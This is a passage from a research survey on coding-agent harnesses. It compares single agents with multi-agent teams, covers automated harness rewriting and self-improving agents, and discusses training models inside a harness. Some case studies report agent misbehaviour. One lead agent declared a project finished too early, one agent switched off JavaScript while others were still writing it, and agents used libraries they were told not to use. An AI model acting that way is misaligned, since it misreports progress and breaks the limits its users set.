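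On SWE-bench Verified, all four kinds of team scored below the single agent, by 1 to 8 points. Each model attempted only 20 tasks per arrangement, so each average covers 160 attempts across eight models and has a standard error of about 4 points. The smaller losses could easily be chance. The 8-point loss for independent teams is more believable, since combining several agents' work without choosing between their solutions is a poor way to fix a bug.

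Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from their data: extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. In their regression, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × *p*

where *p* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at *p* = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45 percent. But the 95 percent interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations even if the second coefficient is exact. The averages don't follow the rule closely either. On WorkBench, the decentralised team improved on a single agent that was already at 63 percent. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent was well below the threshold, and the centralised team still did worse.

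The full regression, which had 20 parameters, correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 percent of held-out cases, but the measurements of coordination added little to its predictions of scores. It explained 37 percent of the variance in held-out results, while a version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 percent.

The budgets in this experiment were also only loosely equal. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues matched the average number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt, and describe no token limit on individual runs. Centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average and single agents 7.2. Small budgets probably put teams at a disadvantage, because messages between agents take a larger share of 4,800 tokens than of the millions a coding agent may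 now use.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave a single agent and several kinds of team equal numbers of thinking tokens, on questions that require linking several facts. The single agent consistently matched or beat the teams. The paper explains this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let *X* be the correct answer, *Y* everything one agent has read, and *Z* the message it writes to another agent. If *Z* depends only on *Y*, then

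*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than its sender had, and a short message usually contains less. However, the theorem concerns what information is available, and a model may use it badly. An agent with a nearly full context window might overlook a fact that another agent would notice in a one-page summary, so a team could still win on long tasks.

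### Subagents on whole programs

Building a program from scratch should suit a team better than fixing a bug, because there is more code to divide. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested this with Codex's built-in subagents on 30 tasks drawn at random from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent writes a Python library from a written specification. In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds an existing program using its documentation and a runnable copy.

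In the team runs, an extra sentence in the prompt allowed the main agent to delegate. The agent did so in every run, typically starting 7 to 10 subagents. The scores are the average percentage of hidden tests passed, so a partly working program gets partial credit.

| Benchmark and model | Single agent | With subagents | Cost with subagents, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 70.6 | 3.8 |
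| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | 3.1 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | 2.6 |

Runs with subagents scored higher in every row, but only by a little. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. With that much noise, the average gain with GPT-5.6 Sol has a standard error of a little over 1 point, so the 1.2-point gain could be due to chance. More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from a single task, on which the score rose from 13 to 88.

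The team's advantage disappears at equal cost. With $3 spent on a ProgramBench task, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent's program passed 68 percent of the tests on average, while the team's passed none. Subagents shortened NL2Repo runs from 27 minutes to 19. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so modules can earn points as soon as they are finished. On ProgramBench, the team took as long as the single agent, and no test can pass until an agent has connected the modules into a working program.

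A smaller trial with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code gave similar results. On ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the score from 90.7 to 95.5 at 3.1 times the cost. On ten NL2Repo tasks, the score fell from 94.4 to 90.5, almost entirely because of one task.

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) built their own harness for *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* and ran it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. Teams again scored higher than single agents, at three to seven times the cost. Samway and colleagues never gave the single agent the team's budget, so their results are more useful for deciding how a team should spend its money than for deciding whether to use a team.

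Planning was the best use of that money. On ProgramBench, this means that workers try out the supplied program and report how it behaves before the lead writes any code. A team that delegated only planning scored as well as one that delegated planning, coding and testing, at half the cost. Cheap models were good enough for this work. Samway and colleagues calculated the points gained over a single agent for each extra $100 spent, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead:

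| Workers | Points per extra $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, planning only | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (a much cheaper model), planning only | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, coding only | −12.0 |

A strong lead can use a weaker model's notes, but it has to integrate that model's code. With 16 Luna planners, the team came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70 percent less. Adding coders or testers beyond four didn't improve the score further. Letting agents message one another while they worked didn't help Sol teams and lowered Luna teams' scores by 4 to 7 points.

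Planning may matter less when the task already comes with a plan. Delegating the coding worked best on the 16 tasks of Commit0-Lite, where the agent receives the file layout and unfinished functions.

Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy ProgramBench tasks, while Lyu and colleagues found them on hard ones. Different reasoning settings may explain this. Samway and colleagues used medium effort, and their single agents stopped after about 20 tool calls, perhaps leaving even easy programs unfinished. Lyu and colleagues used a higher setting.

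### Getting the same benefits from one agent

Lyu and colleagues suspected that subagents helped on hard tasks mainly because single agents stopped too early. All 17 single-agent runs they read ended right after a check passed, although many hidden tests still failed. In one task, the agent rebuilt a database tool and never tested it with a database.

They then added a short instruction to the single agent's prompt, telling it to try out the supplied program's whole interface before writing code and to check every recorded behavior before finishing. The table compares adding this instruction with adding subagents on 16 hard tasks.

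| Model | Single agent's score | Gain from subagents | Extra cost | Gain from instruction | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4 | +8.8 | +275% | +6.7 | +50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5 | +6.0 | +291% | +0.8 | +5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5 | +2.8 | +176% | −1.5 | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction recovered three-quarters of the average gain from subagents. The median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents, so a few tasks account for much of the average. GPT-6.1 Sol worked twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol before stopping, even without the instruction, so it had less to gain from a reminder.

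Lyu and colleagues conclude that subagents help less as models learn to check their own work. The average gains in the table fit that conclusion, but on the ten of the 16 tasks that also belonged to the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.6 with GPT-6 Sol and 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol. With so few tasks and such noisy scores, the true trend could be up or down.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether anything besides early stopping was involved by choosing three hard tasks and having the harness tell the agent to continue every time it stopped. Single agents could run for up to 20 hours and teams usually for up to 4. At equal cost, the team did clearly better than the single agent on delta, a program for viewing differences between files. It performed about the same on a tool that compresses web style sheets and worse on a compiler for the Solidity language.

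One possible reason for a team's advantage is that subagents start with an empty history. A single agent can get the same benefit if the harness clears its context from time to time. Lyu and colleagues took code that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and continued the work either in the same session or in a series of fresh ones. The fresh sessions made faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons, but ended clearly ahead in only one. In that comparison, the old session spent its first hour on the one open item in its notes, while the fresh ones tested the program more widely. A new team starting from the same code did no better than the fresh sessions at equal cost.

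On delta, the team also organised its code better. The single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team split its code across 22 files. Lyu and colleagues also gave a single agent the team's instruction to divide the program into modules, and found that the instruction accounted for at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours. The rest of the lead has no tested explanation.

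Dividing the code also creates gaps between the parts. In an extra experiment, a team rebuilt the interpreter for the Lua language, with one subagent for each of the language's nine standard libraries. Two of the libraries needed access to the interpreter's record of active function calls, but no agent had provided it. That gap accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed. Two of the 30 long team runs ended with a program that wouldn't build, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs.

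### The research system, the compiler and the browser

A case report shows that a system succeeded at a task at least once, and it often describes failures that a benchmark score doesn't include. Unless someone also gave a single agent the same task and budget, the report can't show that using several agents caused the success. A better model, good tests or careful preparation by people might explain it equally well.

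Anthropic compared its research system, which searches the web and other sources to answer a user's question, with a single agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent plans the research and creates subagents that search in parallel. A team of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test, according to a summary by the software company ZenML. Token use explained 80 percent of the variance in performance, so much of the gain may have come from using more tokens. The system uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, but that figure doesn't compare the team with the single agent. Lyu and colleagues note Anthropic's caution that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does.

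The two large coding cases date from early 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project at Anthropic that used Claude Opus 4.6. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes FastRender, a browser that agents built at the coding company Cursor, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) adds details from an interview, and his *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) quotes Cursor's figures for code and tokens.

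| | C compiler | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 16 | about 2,000 at peak |
| Duration | two weeks | several weeks, with one run of a week |
| Code | 100,000 lines | over a million lines |
| Tokens | 2 billion in, 140 million out | trillions |
| Cost | just under $20,000 | not stated |
| Division of work | each agent claims a task | planners create tasks for workers |
| Checks | compiler test suites, comparison with GCC | web standards, screenshots, the Rust compiler |
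| People's role | built and revised the tests and harness | rewrote instructions and harness between runs |

Carlini's harness had no lead agent. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the shared repository, and if two agents claimed the same one, Git forced the later agent to choose another. This worked well while there were many separate test failures to fix. It failed when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

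Carlini solved the problem by changing the tests. The new harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so different agents could now look for different bugs. The same model with the same number of agents had been stuck before the change, which is good evidence that the change mattered. It doesn't show that 16 agents did better than one would have with $20,000.

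The finished compiler can build Linux for three types of processor, and several large programs such as SQLite and PostgreSQL. It passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites. However, it relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and its own assembler and linker were still unreliable. The code it produces runs more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but largely failed, because new features kept breaking old ones. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, was generally impressed by the code.

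The model also contributed to the result. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project, and one of them, Opus 4.5, produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

Cursor tried several designs before one worked. At first, agents of equal rank coordinated through a shared file that only one could lock at a time. Twenty agents got about as much done as one to three would have, because most were waiting for the lock. They also avoided difficult tasks. Carlini's agents managed without a leader partly because each lock covered only one task.

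In a later design, one agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code and merged changes. It had too many duties, and sometimes stopped launching workers or declared the project finished too early. In the final design, planners only plan, and can hand part of their area to additional planners. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested the task. Lin told Willison that most commits (saved sets of changes) merge without conflict, which he credits to how the planners divide the work.

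Cursor also allowed small errors into the shared code. When every commit had to be correct, one typo could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. With the looser rule, the system reached about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady, but the code needs a final round of repairs before release.

Lin also writes that token throughput grew linearly with the number of agents. Throughput measures how fast the system used tokens, and is weak evidence of how much the browser improved. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) has a similar limitation. It finds that tokens per agent are lowest with about eight agents, while total use keeps rising, but a low figure per agent can mean that each agent did less.

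A better way to test large teams is to run the same system with one agent and with many. According to Samway and colleagues, a 2026 project called Agensh did this with 1 to 128 agents on the five hardest ProgramBench tasks, and with up to 1,024 agents on one task.

By January 2026, FastRender could display pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, though somewhat slowly. JavaScript didn't work because an agent had switched it off while others were still writing the code for it. The agents also used existing libraries for some page layout, although the browser was supposed to be written from scratch. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

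Nobody could steer a run once it had started, but people intervened heavily between runs. Lin blames the original instructions for an early browser design that couldn't grow into a full browser. Later instructions listed forbidden libraries, set time limits to make the agents consider speed, and specified "20-100 tasks" for planners because "many tasks" had produced only a few. The Decoder quotes Cursor as concluding that "the harness and models matter, but the prompts matter more", though Cursor ran no controlled comparison of the three.

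## Experiments in which agents rewrite the harness

People wrote most of the harnesses described so far. Because a harness is ordinary code, a coding agent can also improve one by reading how earlier versions failed, editing the code and testing the result. The weights of the model inside the harness don't change. This process usually raises the score on the tasks used for testing, but gains on new tasks are smaller and sometimes zero. On Terminal-Bench, five attempts with the unmodified harness did better than five rounds of rewriting it.

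### The objective, and why the best score misleads

For a fixed model *M*, the aim is to find the harness *H* that maximises

*J*(*H*) = E[*r*(*τ*, *x*)]

where *x* is a task drawn at random from the kind of work in question, *τ* is the full record of *M*'s attempt at it in *H*, and *r* is the reward for that attempt. If the reward is 1 when the tests pass and 0 otherwise, *J*(*H*) is the expected pass rate. Nobody can compute this exactly, so a search program averages the rewards over a limited set of tasks, the search set.

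Picking the harness with the highest average tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose 20 harnesses are equally good and each one's measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, which is roughly what one run on 89 tasks would give if a rerun flips 13 percent of the results. The top scorer will then look about 5 points better than it is, on average. Running it again removes this bias, but some of its edits may still help only on those 89 tasks. Checking for that requires tasks that the search never used.

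### Earlier searches over prompts and agents

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) has a "meta agent" read an archive of earlier agent designs, write a new one in code, test it and add it to the archive. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, the best agent it found scored 13.6 points higher than the best hand-designed one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) applies a similar search to coding agents. It picks an agent from the archive, has that agent edit its own code, and keeps the new version if it still works. The score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 percent.

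GEPA changes only the prompt. A model reads records of past attempts, describes what went wrong and proposes a revision. GEPA keeps several prompts, each of which does well on different examples. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) attempts tasks, draws lessons from the results and adds them to a "playbook" of advice. *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with GPT-5. GEPA raised the pass rate on BIRD-SQL, where the model writes database queries, from 59.4 to 62.6 percent. ACE raised it on BigCodeBench, where the model writes Python functions, from 47.9 to 52.0 percent. ACE's final prompts averaged about 36,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 for GEPA's.

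### How Meta-Harness works

Meta-Harness, which Lee and colleagues published in March 2026, searches over the harness's code and keeps the full history of the search. It works as follows:

1. Run a few existing harnesses on the search set. For each, save the code, the scores and the traces, which are complete records of prompts, tool calls and outputs.
2. Have a coding agent, the proposer, look through these files and write new harnesses.
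3. Reject any new harness that fails a quick test of whether it runs.
4. Run the others on the search set with the fixed model, and save their code, scores and traces too.
5. Repeat from step 2, typically for 20 rounds and about 60 harnesses.

The proposer was Claude Code with Opus 4.6. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far too many for a context window, so the proposer searched the record files with ordinary shell commands. In the Terminal-Bench run, it read a median of 82 files per round. Earlier methods gave the proposing model at most about 30,000 tokens of feedback per step.

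The table compares the resulting harnesses with one main alternative in each case, in percent.

| Tasks | Alternative | Score | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | ACE | 40.9 | 48.6 |
| Olympiad-level mathematics | no retrieval | 34.1 | 38.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 | Terminus-KIRA | 74.7 | 76.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Haiku 4.5 | Goose | 35.5 | 37.6 |

The 7.7-point gain in text classification was measured on held-out examples from three datasets. Most of it came from one dataset, in which the model predicts criminal charges from a case description. Accuracy rose from 29 to 45 percent on that dataset but fell by 2 points on a chemistry dataset. On nine other datasets that the search had not used, the lead over ACE was 2.9 points.

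In mathematics, the harness finds similar solved problems and puts them in the prompt. This raised accuracy on 200 new problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models. Lee and colleagues had used one of the five, GPT-OSS-20B, to select the harness, although they call all five "held-out". The average gain on the other four was about 5.1 points. Most of the gain seems to come from using any retrieval at all, since a standard method that fetches the five most similar problems added 4.0 points.

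The coding results are harder to interpret, because Lee and colleagues searched for harnesses and scored them on the same 89 tasks. The search also started from Terminus-KIRA, a harness that people had already tuned for this benchmark. With Opus 4.6, the search improved on that harness by 1.7 points, which is one or two tasks.

The main change was that the new harness runs a command before the first model call to list the files, programming languages, package managers and available memory, and adds the result to the prompt. This saves the two to four steps an agent would otherwise spend finding this information. Pass rates improved on seven tasks, most of which needed specialised software.

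The proposer's log shows how it found this change. Its first two harnesses combined bug fixes with a new prompt about cleaning up files, and they scored 5.6 and 6.7 points below the starting harness. The proposer blamed the prompt and removed it, and the next version scored only 1.1 points below the starting harness. After three more failures, it stopped changing the loop and added the list of files and software. The prompt is a plausible cause of the lower scores, but a drop of 6 points on a benchmark of this size could also be partly chance.

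### What the proposer needs to read

Lee and colleagues tested which records the proposer needs, again on text classification. The table gives accuracy on the search set, in percent.

| What the proposer could read | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and summaries of the traces | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and raw traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

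The raw traces made by far the largest difference. From a trace, an agent can see that a harness failed because it retrieved the wrong examples. A score doesn't include such details, and summaries apparently left them out. Writing many harnesses independently, without any history, gave a median score of 34.0 and a best of 44.2, so extra proposals alone don't explain the gain.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* reports evidence for the opposite view. Its optimisers, models that edit a harness within a fixed testing budget, made larger gains when they used a smaller share of their actions to read results. They requested full traces only 21 times in 180 runs. But each optimiser chose how much to read, and one that was stuck may have read more. The optimisers also had a score for every development task, which may have been enough to locate the failures.

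The quality of the final harness also depends on the proposer, the model that reads the records and edits the harness. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash in this role. The same budget then paid for more rounds, but the final harnesses were worse because Flash's diagnoses and edits were poorer.

### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

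Lu and colleagues compared several methods on tasks that none of the methods had used during the search. Each method had roughly the same number of trial runs and used GPT-5 throughout. The table shows pass rates in percent, averaged over three searches. The last column shows their own method, HERO, without its second stage, which revises each answer at test time.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GEPA | ACE | Meta-Harness | HERO |
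|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD-SQL | 59.4 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 63.6 |
| BigCodeBench | 47.9 | 50.1 | 52.0 | 45.3 | 52.6 |
| DSCodeBench | 44.7 | 52.1 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 54.8 |
| CypherBench | 74.0 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 85.5 |

GEPA, ACE and HERO improved on the starting prompt on all four benchmarks, so some gains from automatic search carry over to new tasks of the same kind. Meta-Harness scored below the starting prompt on two of the four. It ran for only 4 to 11 rounds, with GPT-5 as the proposer instead of Opus 4.6, and its scores varied by over 2 points between searches on three of the benchmarks. Each task also requires only one short program, so a harness has little to manage.

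HERO's advantage probably comes from accepting edits carefully. It gives the proposing model 32 correct and 32 incorrect programs as examples of what to preserve and what to fix. It then tests each new prompt on separate examples and accepts it only if the fixes outnumber the new failures by at least a small margin. On BIRD-SQL, accepted edits fixed about three examples for every one they broke, compared with 1.2 for ACE. Lu and colleagues were testing their own method, and their main comparison doesn't include a baseline that simply samples more programs.

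In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no average gain on new tasks. They used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), another method that rewrites the whole harness, and split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test. The new harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate by 1.2 points, left GPT-5.4's unchanged and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 1.4 points. With only 34 test tasks, the experiment could easily miss a real gain of a few points.

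Moving to a different benchmark is harder still. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, ran five search methods on 120 tasks from a legal benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.8 as both proposer and worker. They then tested the harnesses on 40 new tasks from the same benchmark and on three other benchmarks of professional work. The gains over the starting harness, in points, were:

| Method | Search tasks | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks |
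|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| AHE | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +4.0 |

The first four methods kept much or all of their gain on new legal tasks and little or none of it elsewhere. Xia and colleagues' method, RRSI, restricts the search. It allows fewer edits per round as the search goes on, has a model reject edits that mention particular tasks, and accepts a harness that costs more only if the score rises enough to justify it. Without these restrictions, the score rose 3.4 points on the search tasks but only 0.6 on the other benchmarks.

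Even RRSI's harness used 55 percent more tokens per attempt than the original, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation accounts for part of the gain. In coding, a search on Terminal-Bench 2.1 raised the score on that benchmark by 6.0 points. It also raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 1.8 points, but that is only nine tasks and could be chance.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, found a specific edit that failed on new data. They ran Meta-Harness on the legal, medical and chemistry datasets from the original paper. The resulting harness included a rule allowing the model to give several answers when there are at least 30 possible labels and their names are short. This suits criminal cases, which can involve several charges. On a dataset of bank customers' questions, where exactly one label is correct, the rule led the model to give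 two labels, and the answer was counted as wrong even though one of them was right.

Harnesses also lose some of their value when the model changes. On three of the four benchmarks in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, every final harness kept only part of its gain when tested with two models that weren't part of the search.

### More attempts in the old harness

Wang and colleagues also compared rewriting the harness with making more attempts with the old one. They used all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and gave each method five attempts or rounds. The table shows the average pass rate of three models when the agents had no access to the hidden tests.

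| Method | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One attempt in the starting harness | 68.2 |
| Five independent attempts, with the model choosing one | 72.3 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 |
| One harness for all tasks, rewritten over five rounds | 67.4 |
| A separate harness for each task, rewritten over five rounds | 71.8 |

Access to the hidden tests helped the search. With that access, a single attempt succeeded 69.7 percent of the time in the rewritten harness, compared with 67.6 percent in the original. But when a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed, independent sampling solved 82.0 percent of tasks and harness rewriting solved 79.0 percent. Most of that gap came from GPT-5.4 mini, and with GPT-5.4 rewriting was slightly ahead.

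Judging the methods this way could undervalue rewriting the harness if the gain carries over to new tasks, though it didn't in the test with 34 new tasks. A developer pays for a harness search once and can then use the result on thousands of tasks, while five attempts cost five times as much on every task. If the gain carried over, rewriting could therefore be worthwhile even if sampling does better on the search tasks.

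*AutoSaddler* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with larger gains than rerunning the original harness achieves. On GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants, searching for a better harness in one simulated environment raised the test score in another by 5.9 points. AutoSaddler reached its best development score after 147 trial runs, about a tenth as many as Meta-Harness needed.

Agents that rewrite harnesses sometimes discover repeated sampling on their own. In one *HarnessOpt-Bench* run, Claude Opus 5 improved a harness that answers questions about company documents. Among other edits, it made the harness run three attempts in parallel and merge the answers. Later versions used four, five and six attempts. The change is useful, but a developer could have made it without an automated search.

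Much of the measured gain can also come from starting with a poor harness. On the same benchmark of company documents, the starting harness scored 34 percent, and Opus 5's best average result was about 78 percent. An unmodified mini-SWE-agent scored 73 percent with the same model, so most of the improvement only brought the harness level with existing software.

### More reliable, or able to do more?

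A new harness might help a model solve tasks that it could never solve before, or only make it succeed more often on tasks that it already solved sometimes. Kim, Seo and colleagues separated the two by giving each harness up to 128 attempts per task. They measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a task has *c* successes in *n* recorded attempts, the estimate is

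1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a task with two successes in four attempts, pass@1 is 1/2 and pass@2 is 5/6.

On the criminal charges dataset, Meta-Harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1 by 25 points but its pass@64 by only 3. In the new harness, the model solved 49 of the 53 tasks it had solved at least once in the old one, plus 7 others. With one attempt, GPT-OSS-20B in the new harness beat GPT-OSS-120B in the old one by 16 points. With 11 or more attempts, the larger model was ahead.

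The 25 points still matter to most users, who get one answer and can't check 64. The result matters more for a search that learns from rare successes, because a harness that makes few new tasks solvable gives it little new to learn from.

A new harness can also make a task solvable by changing what information the model receives. One question in HotpotQA asks about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old harness repeated the question as its second search query and never found the producer's page in 128 attempts. The new one searched for the name found by the first search. It reached the page 125 times, and the model answered correctly 122 times. However, with the optimised harnesses, the model solved 71 to 73 percent of the hard HotpotQA questions within 128 attempts, compared with 71 percent with the old one and 78 percent for a larger model in the old harness.

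Wang and colleagues found their largest gains in unfamiliar games, where the right tools aren't known in advance. On ARC-AGI-3, agents could write notes, skills and tools for each game while playing it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could do this, compared with 43.3 when it could only build on its earlier attempts in a fixed harness. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools that compared successive screens or tracked which moves led where. The limit was 2,000 game actions, so the tokens used to write tools didn't count toward it. Each harness served only one game, so the result shows that an agent can adapt to a task but doesn't establish that it can design a generally better harness.

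### Self-improvement with fixed weights

Whether such gains could build on one another depends on what the agent may edit. In Meta-Harness, Claude Code edits a separate program that classifies texts or works in a terminal. A better text classifier doesn't help Claude Code write the next proposal. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model that works in the harness also proposes changes to it, but the paper describes these as bounded edits under fixed benchmarks, not open-ended self-improvement.

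The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer because its agent edits the code it runs on, so a better editing tool can help with the next edit. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version tests each change instead. Its designers fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, so the agent can't alter them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, in which the agent can also edit the procedure that produces the changes.

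For gains to compound, a better harness would have to make an agent better at improving harnesses. *HarnessOpt-Bench* found little evidence of this. It tested five models as optimisers, each in its maker's harness and in two general ones, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The makers' harnesses beat OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons and mini-SWE-agent in only 6. The choice of model made a clearer difference. Among five Claude and five GPT releases from November 2025 to July 2026, newer models generally produced larger gains.

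Returns also fell quickly on both GAIA and Terminal-Bench as the starting harness improved. On GAIA, optimisers captured 31 percent of the available improvement when they started from a stub, but only 2 percent when they started from a working research agent. Gains could still compound, because nobody had built the optimisers' own harnesses specifically to improve other harnesses.

*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that part of the gain from a better harness could be trained into the next model's weights. Better harnesses produce better records of completed work, which developers can use as training data.

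## Models trained for a particular harness

Most experiments on harnesses treat the model's training as finished. But many developers now train models by running them inside a harness, so the weights reflect that harness's tools and rules. This makes the gain from the harness hard to separate from the gain from training. In one experiment that varied both, a better harness added about 3 points for a model trained without it and almost 6 for a model trained with it.

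### How a model learns a harness's habits

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times in the harness, tests grade each result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. In a common version, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on the attempt's "advantage",

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

where *r* is 1 if the attempt passed and 0 if it failed, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of *r* over all attempts at that task. If two of eight attempts pass, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

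The algorithm reinforces everything the model wrote in a successful attempt, including its tool calls. If the harness has an edit tool that requires an exact copy of the old text, attempts with careless copies run into errors and fail more often, so training makes exact copying more likely. Training also reinforces habits such as when to run tests and when to stop. Training in this harness gives the model no practice with Codex's patch format.

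*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained three copies of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the same 2,699 tasks, each in a different unmodified harness. A proxy between the harness and the model recorded the exact tokens of every call, because a harness may rewrite the conversation history before the next call. The table shows each copy's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, in percent, when tested in the harness it was trained in.

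| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 64.0 | 70.4 | 6.4 |
| Claude Code | 62.4 | 68.2 | 5.8 |
| OpenCode | 57.2 | 66.6 | 9.4 |

The reported gains are probably a little too high, because Du and colleagues use each copy's best score on this benchmark during training. The copies' average attempt also grew much more in OpenHands, from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens, than in Claude Code, from 41,000 to 51,000.

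### Which companies train this way

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account of this kind of training. It describes how Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in the same harness that customers use. Cursor also ran a copy of its production servers so that tools such as code search would behave realistically.

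Composer 2 also learned to write its own compaction summaries, which most harnesses produce with a separate prompt. The reward for the final code also applies to the summaries, so training discourages summaries that lose important details. Cursor reports fewer errors and much lower token use than with prompt-based compaction.

Cursor's scores show how hard it is to separate better programming from familiarity with a harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 percent in Cursor's harness and Composer 2 scored 73.7. But Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 in its own setup, and against that score Composer 2's gain would be 0.7 points instead of 8.6. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 beat Kimi K2.5 by 14.4 points in Cursor's harness and still beat the score Moonshot reported by 10.9, so familiarity is a less likely explanation there.

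OpenAI employees have described similar training. Willison (2026) quotes Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer, as writing that Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness" and that OpenAI shapes the harness around the model. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, told LinearB that coupling model and harness gives "a lift in capabilities". Neither gave a measurement. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* advises developers of other harnesses to start from OpenAI's standard prompt and adopt its patch tool. In a later guide, for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI calls such tool changes "a major lever" for performance.

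Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code, but they present the resulting advantage as speculation.

### What happens in another harness

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four fine-tuned open models and their two base models. Two of the fine-tuned models (SWE-Lego and Nebius) were trained on runs recorded in OpenHands, and the other two on other data. The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, in percent.

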